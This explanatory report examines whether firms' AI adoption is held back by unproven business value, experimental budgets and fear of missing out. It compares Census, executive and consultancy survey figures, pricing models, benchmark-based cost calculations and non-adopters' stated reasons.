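# Whether AI adoption in firms is limited by unproven business value, budget experimentation and fear of missing out

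## The claim, and what it would mean for AI adoption to be limited

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material on request. Most of its business use relies on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made these models widely known, on November 30, 2022, and many firms have since bought access to it or a competitor. Fewer firms use the technology deeply, and most cannot show that it has raised their profit.

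A common explanation for limited AI adoption in firms has three parts. Firms hold back because nobody has proved that generative AI pays. The money they do spend comes from experimental budgets, so they can easily stop spending it. And they buy out of fear of missing out, because competitors are buying or may buy, before they have their own evidence that the purchase is worth it.

The explanation comes largely from people who invest in, or write about, the companies that sell AI. One of the fullest versions is *How to Spot ERR*, which Jamin Ball, an investor at Altimeter Capital, published in his newsletter, Clouded Judgement, in June 2025. Software investors value annual recurring revenue, the income from customers who sign long contracts and mostly renew them. Ball uses "experimental run rate revenue" for income that looks similar but may vanish. His warning signs include a customer who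 cannot define the return it expects, money from a catch-all budget, a trial that the customer can cancel, and "tourist customers", who buy because everyone else is doing so. *ERR vs. ARR*, a newsletter article that builds on his idea, combines the signs into one account of short pilots, discretionary innovation budgets and buyers who copy their competitors. In the trade press, ITPro's *Sluggish AI returns ignored as ‘fear of missing out’ continues driving investment* more bluntly attributes Britain's AI boom to fear rather than results.

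Ball was writing for founders who need to know whether their income will last. He draws on conversations with customers of companies he was assessing, and he gives no counts. Those customers had all bought something, and the lack of proven value had not stopped the ones who told him "My boss told me I needed to infuse AI into our workflow". His evidence therefore better supports the idea that AI purchases are fragile than the idea that uncertainty keeps firms from buying.

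### What a firm buys

A firm can buy generative AI in several forms, and the form affects how easily it can start and stop. The simplest is a seat, which lets one employee use a chatbot and its attached tools for a fixed fee. OpenAI charges $20 per user per month for a Standard seat on its ChatGPT Business plan if the firm pays annually, and $100 for a Premium seat with higher usage limits. Firms can buy credits for usage beyond a seat's limits.

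With metered access, the firm connects its own software to a model and the supplier charges for each token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Some large customers now pay for the chatbot by usage as well. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes token-based agreements in which the company charges for usage in dollars at rates fixed in the contract. A firm may also get generative AI inside software it already has, such as the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's office programs, in which case it may hardly make a decision to adopt it.

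Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and so use many more tokens than chatbots do. In April 2026 OpenAI began selling seats that include only Codex, its programming agent, with no fixed fee. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) pitched them at small groups that wanted to start a pilot and prove value before expanding. OpenAI stopped offering new Codex-only seats on Business plans that June. Standard seats also include Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*, so a firm that thinks it is buying a chatbot may be buying an agent too.

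These arrangements affect what an outsider can learn from sales. A firm that loses interest in a tool it pays for by the seat keeps paying until the contract ends, so its spending overstates its use. If the firm pays by usage, its bill falls as soon as it uses the tool less. Ball attributes experimental revenue partly to the spread of usage-based pricing, which commits customers less. Token counts have a different weakness. A panellist at an event held by The Information pointed out that a huge problem may take five tokens and a tiny one a hundred thousand.

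A pilot is a limited trial of a system, with a small budget and no commitment to full use. Production is regular use in the firm's real work, after any pilot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of when firms should commit to AI, treats learning as the payoff of a pilot. The firm learns which tasks to choose, how to prepare its data and how to check the output, but forgoes the operating benefit of full deployment. On that view, a pilot can serve its purpose even if the firm cancels it.

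Return on investment (ROI) is benefit minus cost, divided by cost, over a stated period. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 in a year on an AI system and counts $130,000 of benefit. Its ROI is 30 percent. But if the benefit consists of staff hours saved, and the firm neither cuts its wage bill nor sells anything more, its EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, the measure of operating profit in several surveys) falls by $100,000. Both figures can be correct, which is one reason arguments about whether AI "pays" so often go unresolved. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* adds that a return takes a while to become visible in a company's income.

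### Use, depth and gain

Adoption here means that a firm uses AI in at least one part of its business. Depth of use is how many of the firm's functions, tasks and workers use AI, and how intensively. Gain is what the firm gets from using AI. Any of these can be limited while the others are not. For example, a firm may buy AI licenses for all its workers and see hardly any use, or it may earn a great deal from one narrow system.

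Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, therefore asked executives separately whether their firms use AI, how much time they themselves spend using it, and how it has affected employment and productivity. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, divides use further into use by the firm as a whole, in its business functions and in its workers' tasks. These levels do not always match, because workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it for tasks.

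Usage records show more closely how much firms use AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, analysed activity in ChatGPT Enterprise, the centrally managed workspace that OpenAI sells to organisations. For public companies, they count messages, tokens and weekly active users per employee, which lets them distinguish heavy use by a few people from light use by many. If an organisation keeps its workspace but nobody uses it for a week, they record that week as zero. Their data exclude use through personal accounts, metered access to the models and competitors' products, so they cannot tell whether a firm outside their data uses AI.

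*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score large American companies' annual reports from 1 to 5 on the firm's own use of AI. A score of 1 means no sign of use, 4 means production and 5 means deep integration, with exploration and piloting in between. A 4 also requires the firm to state that it expects cost savings or revenue. The scale therefore mixes depth of use with expected gain, and a company that runs AI through much of its operations but writes nothing about money could score 3, the same as firms that are still piloting.

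Firms also bought earlier technologies without putting them to use. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, called this the assimilation gap and measured it for three software technologies by comparing the cumulative number of firms that had acquired each one with the number that had deployed it. They found a very pronounced gap for computer-aided software engineering tools, and smaller but still significant gaps for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages. Relational databases nonetheless became standard business software. Sales figures can therefore overstate how widely a technology is used, but a wide gap is weak evidence that the technology will fail.

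Whether adoption is "limited" also depends on what it is compared with. Almost every firm uses AI for less than current models can do, but some firms may already use it as much as is profitable. A roofing firm with no profitable use for a chatbot, for example, is not being held back. The claim about unproven value requires comparing adoption with profitable use, because it implies that some firms would profit from AI and are not using it.

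### What each part of the claim predicts

If the value of AI is unproven, firms should buy less of it than they would with good evidence. This reasoning is standard in the economics of technology. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) describes the firm's choice as one between adopting now and deferring the decision. The benefits of a new technology arrive over years, but much of the cost, particularly the cost of learning to use it, comes at the start, and the firm cannot recover it. A firm that doubts the benefits therefore has a reason to wait, and the reason is stronger when the unrecoverable cost is larger. Doubt should strongly discourage an insurer from rebuilding the way it handles claims, but hardly affect a purchase of a few dozen $20 seats.

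If this part of the claim is right, firms without AI should give the lack of evidence as their reason, firms that measured a good return should expand their use, and large, irreversible projects should lag furthest behind. The claim would be weaker if non-users mostly gave other reasons, or if firms expanded without measuring anything. It would be weaker still if firms measured a good return and kept their use of AI small, because a lack of proof could not explain their limited use.

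Fear of missing out leads firms to buy AI when they would otherwise have waited, so it cannot by itself explain why a firm has no AI. It might explain shallow use, since a manager who buys AI to satisfy the board has met that goal once the contract is signed. However, Rice (2026), in *Analyst Take*, a note from the research firm Gartner, describes the fear as a worry that competitors will race ahead because they are using AI successfully, and a firm that believed this might commit to using AI seriously. The fear best explains shallow use where a firm copies only what it can see of its competitors, which is mainly their announcements and purchases.

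A purchase is evidence of fear of missing out if it follows a competitor's, comes before any evaluation and leads to little use. A purchase that follows the firm's own successful trial, or leads to heavy use, is evidence against it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because firms in one industry do similar work and might buy in the same year even if none of them watched the others. Copying can also be reasonable, since a competitor that has kept a system for two years probably knows something about it.

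If firms buy AI from experimental budgets, we should see many small trials and few lasting systems. Madrona's *Selling AI in 2026* describes easy first sales and hard renewals from a venture capital firm's point of view. Outlook Business' *As AI Start-Ups Ride a Wave of ‘Curiosity Revenue’* covers the same spending from the sellers' side. Hall gives a general reason to expect this pattern: a firm can easily reverse a decision when it has sunk little cost and the benefit is uncertain. She connects this with fashions in business practice. Money from innovation funds, contracts without a minimum spend and steep falls at renewal would all support this part of the claim. Payment from ordinary departmental budgets, with renewals and rising use among older customers, would count against it. A high rate of abandoned pilots is weaker evidence than it appears, since firms run pilots partly to find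 and abandon the bad ones. It would help to know whether the firms later came back with something better.

All three parts of the claim can be true of the same firm at different times. A firm might buy seats out of fear of missing out, pay for them from an innovation fund, and then refuse to buy more because their value is unproven. ITPro describes something like this sequence in 2026, with firms setting a higher bar for tools they first approved on a promise of productivity or under competitive pressure. But anyone who defends the whole claim has to specify which firms and which stage of adoption it covers. Otherwise no result could count against it, because few purchases could be explained by unproven value and many by fear.

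The number of buyers is poor evidence of value. Abrahamson (1991) complained in *Managerial Fads and Fashions* that research on the spread of innovations tended to assume that innovations benefit adopters, which made it hard to ask when inefficient ones spread or when firms reject efficient ones. Nelson, Peterhansl and Sampat (2004) distinguish models of adoption in *Why and how innovations get adopted* by how strong the evidence is that the innovation works and how far each adoption makes further adoption more worthwhile.

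### Rival explanations

Other causes could also explain why many firms buy AI but make only shallow use of it and see little profit. AI may not suit much of a firm's work, in which case its value is low rather than unproven, and better evidence would lead to fewer purchases. Yu and colleagues stress that a firm can hand over a task only when a model does it accurately enough, and that a firm that cannot afford to build its own model has to wait until a general-purpose one is good enough.

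A firm's staff and processes may not be ready for AI. Hall considers training and reorganisation a more important cost than the purchase price, and she reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that the full cost of adopting networked computer systems was about ten times the cost of the hardware. If anything similar holds for AI, a low price per seat understates the cost of using it in production. Yu and colleagues add that a firm's management practices may fit the new technology badly at first, so results get worse before they improve. A firm in this position can be convinced of AI's business value and still make little use of it.

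Privacy and security concerns can stop a firm that has no doubts about the benefit of AI, such as a hospital that will not send patient records to an outside supplier. Running costs can stop a firm whose pilot went well, if the pilot used a chatbot at a flat fee and the production system is an agent billed by usage. Firms may also worry about depending on a vendor. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of remote work and generative AI, codes for this obstacle, along with difficult integration, doubts about accuracy and resistance from employees.

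The last rival explanation is rational waiting. Tewari argues that rapid progress can give a firm good reason to put off full deployment even as AI becomes more valuable, because a system installed today may capture only part of next year's improvement. This is the hardest explanation to distinguish from unproven value, since in both cases the firm holds off because it is uncertain. A successful pilot should persuade a firm that wanted proof of value, but it may not hurry a firm that is waiting for a better model.

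## How much firms use AI, and how far that is behind what AI can do

Estimates of AI adoption in firms range from about 18 percent to about 90 percent. Yotzov and colleagues found that recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten. At the end of 2025, two public institutions produced US estimates of 18 and 78 percent within a few weeks of each other. People who think adoption is limited and people who sell AI can each quote a figure that suits them, so it helps to know how many firms hold back before asking why.

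### The surveys

The low figure comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees. The Bureau splits them into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions once every twelve weeks for a year. Only about 10 percent respond, but that still came to roughly 117,000 businesses in the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added the detailed AI questions used in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

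Until autumn 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". That wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function instead.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69 percent said their firms used AI. A firm counted as using AI if it used any of seven technologies, including text generation with large language models, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Central banks run the American, British and German panels, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. In the United States and Britain, recruiters confirm executives' identities by telephone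 before adding them to an online panel, and the executives are not paid. The researchers prefer this approach because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

The highest figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 89 percent of respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online in May and June 2026. Thirty-six percent of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs, more than a quarter are middle managers or staff who manage nobody.

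*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compares the US Census figures with the American part of the executive survey and with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs. Nathan Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, compares the old and new Census questions. The table lists their figures in order, along with those from the Bureau's detailed questions.

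| What the figure counts (United States) | Date | Percent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in producing goods or services | Sept 2025 | 10 | Goldschlag |
| Firms that used AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, weighted by employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 41 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
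| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | 41 | Allen |
| Executives' firms that use large language models, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 | 54 | Allen |
| Executives' firms that use any of seven AI technologies, unweighted | Nov 2025 | 69 | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 | 78 | Allen |

### Why the figures differ

Reported AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The Census figure rose from 10 percent in September 2025 to 17.3 percent in November. Most of that jump must come from the new question, since the share had risen only from 4.6 to 10 percent between early 2024 and September 2025. In manufacturing, the new question more than doubled reported use, according to Allen, presumably because manufacturers were using AI in the office and not on the production line.

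Critics of the Census Bureau's old question included Ramp, whose *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put adoption at 46.6 percent in January 2026. Ramp sells company cards and expense software, and it counts a firm as an adopter if the firm pays for AI. By September 2026 more than half of businesses were paying, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp was right that the old question missed a lot of use, but its data describe the kind of firm that manages its spending through Ramp. Payment data also don't show whether anyone uses the product, and they miss free chatbots and AI that comes inside software the firm already had.

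The executives' survey lists seven technologies, which probably raises their figure too. Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms use at least one technology on the list, but only 41 percent use large language models to generate text. In the United States, the figure falls from 78 to 54 percent when only language models are counted. The list's breadth alone doesn't explain this, since the Census question also names machine learning as an example of AI. Seeing "image processing using machine learning" as a box to tick may remind a factory's finance director of inspection cameras that a general question about AI might not bring to mind.

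Since November 2025, though, the Census and McKinsey have asked nearly the same question. The Census asks whether a firm used AI in any business function in the last two weeks, and McKinsey asks whether it regularly uses AI in at least one. Yet the Census figure was about 20 percent when McKinsey's was 89 percent. Nearly all of that difference must come from whom they ask and how they count, rather than from the wording of the questions.

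Weighting is the easiest part to measure. Suppose one firm has 910 employees and uses AI, and nine firms have 10 employees each and do not. Ten percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the employees work for a firm that does. The American economy is somewhat similar. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms and 56 percent of employment, by Allen's figures, and they use AI more. Weighting by employees raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent. The 69 percent in the executive survey is also mostly weighted. Yotzov and colleagues explained in a June 2026 presentation that they weight the American, British and German answers by employment, but not the Australian ones. The 69 percent is therefore closer to the share of employees whose firm uses AI than to the share of firms that use it.

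Much of the gap between the American figures of 18 and 78 percent must come from the questions, the people who answer them and the firms that agree to take part. Allen thinks the biggest reason is probably the mix of firms in each sample and the choice of what to count, but the weighted Census figure makes this doubtful. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points. A different mix of large and small firms could not account for the rest, because even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37 percent told the Census Bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI.

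About 10 or 11 percent of people who fill in the Census form say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Even if all of those firms used it, the figure for the end of 2025 would be only about 29 percent. A more serious problem is that some respondents answer "no" because a few colleagues using a chatbot seems too minor to count. The worker survey suggests that this happens often. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the Census data, the firms where any workers use AI in their tasks also employ 41 percent of workers. Both figures could be exactly right only if nearly everyone in those firms used it, which is hard to believe. The comparison is rough, because the worker survey sampled households and so included people outside the Census sample, such as government employees. Even so, the Census probably understates how many firms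 have somebody using AI at work.

Executives may overstate AI use. Allen suggests that senior leaders now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, though he treats this as an open question.

The choice to take part is the hardest influence to measure. Only one in ten firms returns the Census form, and nobody knows whether AI users are more or less likely to do so. The executives in the central banks' panels have agreed to answer questions every month or quarter without pay. Yotzov and colleagues defend their panels by showing that the sales and employment growth reported in the American and British ones tracks national statistics. This is good evidence that those two panels reflect business conditions, but a panel could track employment perfectly and still contain too many executives who like new technology. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world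 output, which doesn't correct for company size or for who chooses to answer a consultancy's questions on AI. Its 89 percent is best read as a figure for large organisations with an interest in AI.

The Census is still the best source for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI, and Allen agrees. He treats the executives' figure as a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools.

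### Adoption by size, sector and country

In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of American businesses with employees used AI in some business function, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. Both figures appear in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which Kent Applied, a healthcare AI consultancy, tabulates the Bureau's releases.

Since October 19, 2026, an executive order has required the Census Bureau to ask firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the new question, which also has a longer list of examples, such as coding, forecasting and pricing. Adoption was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2 percent, the latest figure, in the first with the new wording, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

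Firms have predicted this growth fairly well. In the winter of 2025–26, respondents' plans implied that adoption would reach 22 percent within six months, and by July it was between 21 and 22 percent. Goldschlag found that expectations under the old question also predicted adoption well. Adoption on this scale therefore looks more planned than rushed.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison averaged the Bureau's six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that AI was used by 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249, and 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, use varies little with size. Firms with one to four employees, at 23.3 percent, were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine, at 21.1 percent.

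Sector matters at least as much as size. In early May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, about 14 percent in retail, and 19.8 percent nationally. At the end of 2025, 8 percent of hotels and restaurants used it. Rates were much higher among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent of which were using AI by the winter of 2025–26. The national rate is low partly because the country has many small restaurants, shops and building firms, so it is a poor benchmark for judging whether a bank is behind.

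Among the four countries in the executive survey, AI adoption is highest in the United States, at 78 percent, followed by Britain at 71, Germany at 65 and Australia at 59. The Australian figure is unweighted. The unweighted American figure is 69 percent, which narrows the gap between the two countries from 19 percentage points to 10. In Britain, the only one of the four with an earlier survey, adoption rose from 61 percent in early 2025 to 71 percent about nine months later.

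Figures for workers vary more between countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, found that 12 percent used generative AI for their jobs. National rates ranged from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so these rates are well out of date, but the differences between countries may have lasted longer. Workers in jobs suited to AI were more likely to take it up in countries where more people regularly use computers at work and employers provide more training.

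### How deeply firms use it

Most adopters use AI for only a few purposes. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer. The most common are sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Production and distribution are among the least common. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85 percent report using it for writing or editing, 50 percent for searching for information or technical help, and 47 percent for analysing documents. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, two thirds of users rely on AI only to help people with tasks, and most firms that have used it to replace tasks have replaced only a small number.

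Workers use AI in their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms use it in a business function. So in at least 5 percent of all firms, workers use AI although the firm reports not using it in a business function. For example, an accountant might draft letters with a free chatbot. The reverse also happens, since a shop could have an automated assistant answering customers on its website while none of its staff use AI.

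McKinsey's respondents report broader use, as one would expect from larger organisations. Fifty-six percent say their organisations use AI in three or more functions, up from 51 percent in 2025. Among organisations that use AI, the share scaling it across the business rose from 38 to 44 percent, and the rest are still experimenting or running pilots. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that the share scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones.

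People also spend little time using AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues average 1.5 hours a week. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that about 3,000 American employees average 1.8 hours, less than 5 percent of a 40-hour week. In late 2025, only 12 percent of American workers used generative AI for work every day. But hours are becoming a weaker measure of AI use, because an agent can keep working while the employee does something else.

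Records of actual use show much faster growth than any of these surveys. Chatterji and colleagues found that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, so about half the total growth came from firms that already had the product. A count of adopters would not show that half. Most of the total growth came from ordinary chatbot use rather than agents.

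OpenAI did the study itself, which is a reason to be careful about what the figures represent, even if the records are accurate. The total could grow fourfold because a few very large customers expanded while most did little. It could also grow because the models began to write longer answers. The customers are also unusually large. Among American public companies, the median adopter has 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter has 424. Larger adopters use the product less per employee, so a big contract may still mean light use.

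Use accelerated in early 2026 among firms that had adopted at quite different times, which suggests that the growth reflects more than customers gradually getting used to the product. If that were the only cause, use would have accelerated at different dates. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers generally, and better models are an obvious candidate.

### How far use is behind capability

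The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real, complete paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

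The agent fails on 59 percent of projects, and a firm doesn't know in advance which ones, so it can't simply hand over the other 41 percent of its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, running the agent costs $50, and checking the result costs $100. If the agent fails, the firm also pays the freelancer. With a success rate of 41.3 percent, the average project costs about $444, a saving of 11 percent. With a success rate of 21 percent, it costs $545, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. The firm breaks even at 30 percent. If checking costs $200, the firm loses money even with the best model. The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every failure.

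On these invented but not unreasonable numbers, an AI system could improve from 2.5 to 21 percent and it still wouldn't be worthwhile for any firm to hand over a project. Another improvement of similar size would make it worthwhile. Adoption therefore doesn't have to rise smoothly with benchmark scores, and a firm that handed over none of this work in October 2025 wasn't behind in any useful sense.

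Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most work inside a firm, because they come with a brief and end with something to deliver. A claims handler at an insurer works with several internal systems, knows which customers have complained before, and has a manager who answers for mistakes. An agent that could do each step might still lack the access or background knowledge to do the job. Goldschlag says that putting AI into business processes is not like flipping a switch. Tara Balakrishnan, an associate partner at McKinsey, argues in *The state of AI in 2026* that the limiting factor is increasingly the organisation's ability to absorb change. McKinsey sells help with organisational change, but the argument fits the gap between what agents can do on a test and how few smaller organisations have expanded their use of them.

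The index can also understate the value of AI. It gives no credit for a draft that a professional could finish in half the time, yet most firms use AI this way, to help people rather than replace them. Many of these firms found AI useful even when the best agent could complete only one freelance project in forty.

The size of the lag therefore depends on the kind of use. Chatbots have been able to help with writing, searching and summarising for years, but three quarters of American employers still say they don't use AI in any business function or don't know whether they do. Some of these employers have little suitable work, and others have staff whose use of AI isn't counted. But these reasons probably don't account for all of them, because even in the information sector, where the work suits AI about as well as anywhere, reported use was only about 40 percent in May 2026. For tasks like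 these, the lag is large but shrinking. The Census figure rose by nearly eight percentage points in a year, and firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise used it far more.

For whole projects, the lag is newer and almost certainly growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, to 41.3 percent in November 2026. Comparing the size of that rise with the growth in adoption means little, because the scores and adoption rates measure different things. The timing is more informative, because no firm could have reorganised its work around the top-scoring model by the time of the latest surveys. Even a firm convinced of AI's value would need months to choose the work, connect its systems and train its staff, and by then there would probably be a better model.

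Adoption has not been slow by historical standards. Goldschlag notes that the share of employed American adults who used a computer at work rose from about 25 percent in 1984 to about 50 percent in 1997. Electricity's share of the horsepower in American manufacturing rose from 9 percent in 1909 to 53 percent in 1929. Generative AI reached 41 percent of American workers within three years of ChatGPT's release. Firms' use of AI is far behind what it can do mainly because the technology has improved so quickly, and it would be behind even if nobody doubted AI's business value. The size of the lag alone is therefore poor evidence that unproven value is limiting adoption.

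## What firms that do not use AI give as their reasons

If unproven value keeps firms from using AI, firms that don't use it should say so. Two American surveys asked such firms for their reasons in the winter of 2025–26. The most common reason was that AI is not mature enough in one survey, and that it does not apply to the business in the other. Neither survey's published answers include anything like unproven value, so readers can only infer that reason from other answers.

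### Two American surveys

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on the CFO Survey, a quarterly survey of senior finance executives run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. At the end of 2025, 603 of the roughly 2,500 executives on the panel answered questions about AI, and another 145, including Duke alumni, answered supplementary surveys by mid-January. Their firms are much larger than the typical American business, with a median of 118 employees. Fifty-nine percent of the firms had spent money on AI in the past 12 months. Executives at the other firms, about 300, could choose any number of reasons from a list to explain why their firms had not.

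In the survey supplement used in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months to choose their reasons from a similar list. These firms made up 56 percent of all firms, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The national results in the table below come from *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI*, an analysis of the Bureau's data by LendingTree, a loan marketplace. LendingTree leaves out two of the reasons, so for those the table uses the NC Department of Commerce's figures for North Carolina, which is close to the national average on most of the survey's other measures.

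| Reason | CFO Survey: firms that had not spent on AI (percent) | Census: firms not planning to use AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology not mature enough | 42 | 13 (North Carolina) |
| Workers untrained, or lack of skilled staff | 36 | 6 (North Carolina) |
| Privacy or security | 36 | 21 |
| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 33 | 22 |
| Not applicable to the business | 21 | 62 |
| Too expensive | 18 | 7 |
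| Lack of required data | 11 | 5 |
| Earlier use did not meet expectations | 7 | 3 |
| Laws or regulations | 4 | 3 |

JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) reports that nearly 82 percent of firms with fewer than five employees answered "not applicable," compared with 62 percent of firms nationally. The 82 percent is probably a mistake, or a figure for some narrower group. Firms with fewer than five employees make up roughly six in ten American employers, so if 82 percent of them gave this answer, only about 30 percent of larger firms could have done so. Such a sudden drop would be odd, because firms with one to four employees use AI about as often as firms with five to nine.

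### Why the answers differ

The two surveys offered nearly identical lists of answers, so the lists explain little of the gap on "not applicable". They may explain the gap on skills, because the finance executives could say that their workers were "not yet adequately trained on AI", while the Bureau's option was a lack of skilled staff. A dental practice whose skilled receptionists have never used a chatbot could report a lack of AI training but not a lack of skilled staff.

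A bigger difference is who answered. The executives were explaining why their firms had not spent money on AI in the past year. Across the whole sample, 85 percent expected to spend something on AI in 2026, up from 59 percent in 2025, so roughly two thirds of the firms that had spent nothing expected to start within a year. The Bureau did not ask firms with such plans its question. If every executive who chose "not applicable" worked for a firm in the remaining third, then about 60 percent of that third chose it, which is almost exactly the Census figure. The match is partly luck, since an executive might think AI irrelevant and still expect to pay for some. But it shows that the surveys' results can be consistent for firms that are staying away from AI.

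Smaller firms are also more likely to say that AI is not useful to them. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analyse a December 2025 survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission, covering around 6,000 firms in 12 countries. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 23 percent said they made little or no use of AI because it was not useful to them, compared with 12 percent of firms with 50 to 250 employees and 8 percent of larger ones. One reason for the difference is that a large firm can spread the fixed cost of a new technology over more sales, as the OECD's *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence* points out. For example, a tool that saves 2 percent of the time spent on invoices is worth a lot to a firm with forty bookkeepers but almost nothing to one whose owner does the invoices.

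Both surveys probably miss some of the firms most relevant to the claim about unproven value. In the Census supplement, 22 percent of firms did not know whether they would use AI in the next six months, and the Bureau did not ask them why. A firm waiting for proof would more naturally answer "don't know" than "no", though some of these firms may not be waiting for anything. In a Japanese survey described by the OECD, the share of firms unsure about adopting AI or internet-connected devices fell from 16 to 8 percent between 2018 and 2020, while the share with no plans to adopt them rose from 63 to 70 percent. Adoption fell from 14 to 12 percent between 2019 and 2020. But those firms were considering an earlier generation of technology, and many American firms that were undecided last winter may since have decided to use AI.

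### What "not applicable" and "immature" can mean

If 56 percent of American employers have no plans to use AI, and 62 percent of those say it is not applicable, then about a third of all employers say so. They are very unlikely to be right if they mean this literally, because the most common use of generative AI at work is writing emails and documents, and nearly every business writes emails. Even in construction, where much of the work is physical, 12 percent of firms used AI in spring 2026.

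But firms that answer "not applicable" may mean "not worth the trouble", and they could easily be right. Suppose a chatbot would save a plumber ten minutes of writing a week. If her time is worth $40 an hour, she gains about $29 a month and pays $20 for a subscription. If she needs four hours to choose the tool and learn to use it, she will take about a year and a half to recover the value of that time. She has no reason to commission a study of the return on AI, and a good one would probably show that the tool isn't worth her trouble.

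Some firms may also say AI is not applicable to them because they don't know what it can do. When the Census Bureau first included this question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in the winter of 2023–24, 81 percent of those not expecting to use AI said it was not applicable, and 7 percent said they did not know enough about what it could do. Two years later the figures were 62 and 22 percent. The work of barbers and builders had not changed much in that time, so some owners who once dismissed AI seem to have realised that they knew little about it. However, the Bureau had also widened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, which for a barber could include answering booking messages with a chatbot. The new wording must explain some of the fall in "not applicable" answers, but it is not known how much.

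"Immature" is even harder to interpret. The option that executives ticked was that AI is "not a mature enough technology yet", and it did not mention benefit. Baslandze and colleagues describe it as a belief that AI is not yet mature enough to be beneficial, which sounds a lot like unproven value. Executives may have ticked it for different reasons. Some may have been thinking of made-up figures in a financial report or products that change every few months, while others may want to see a competitor make money from AI first.

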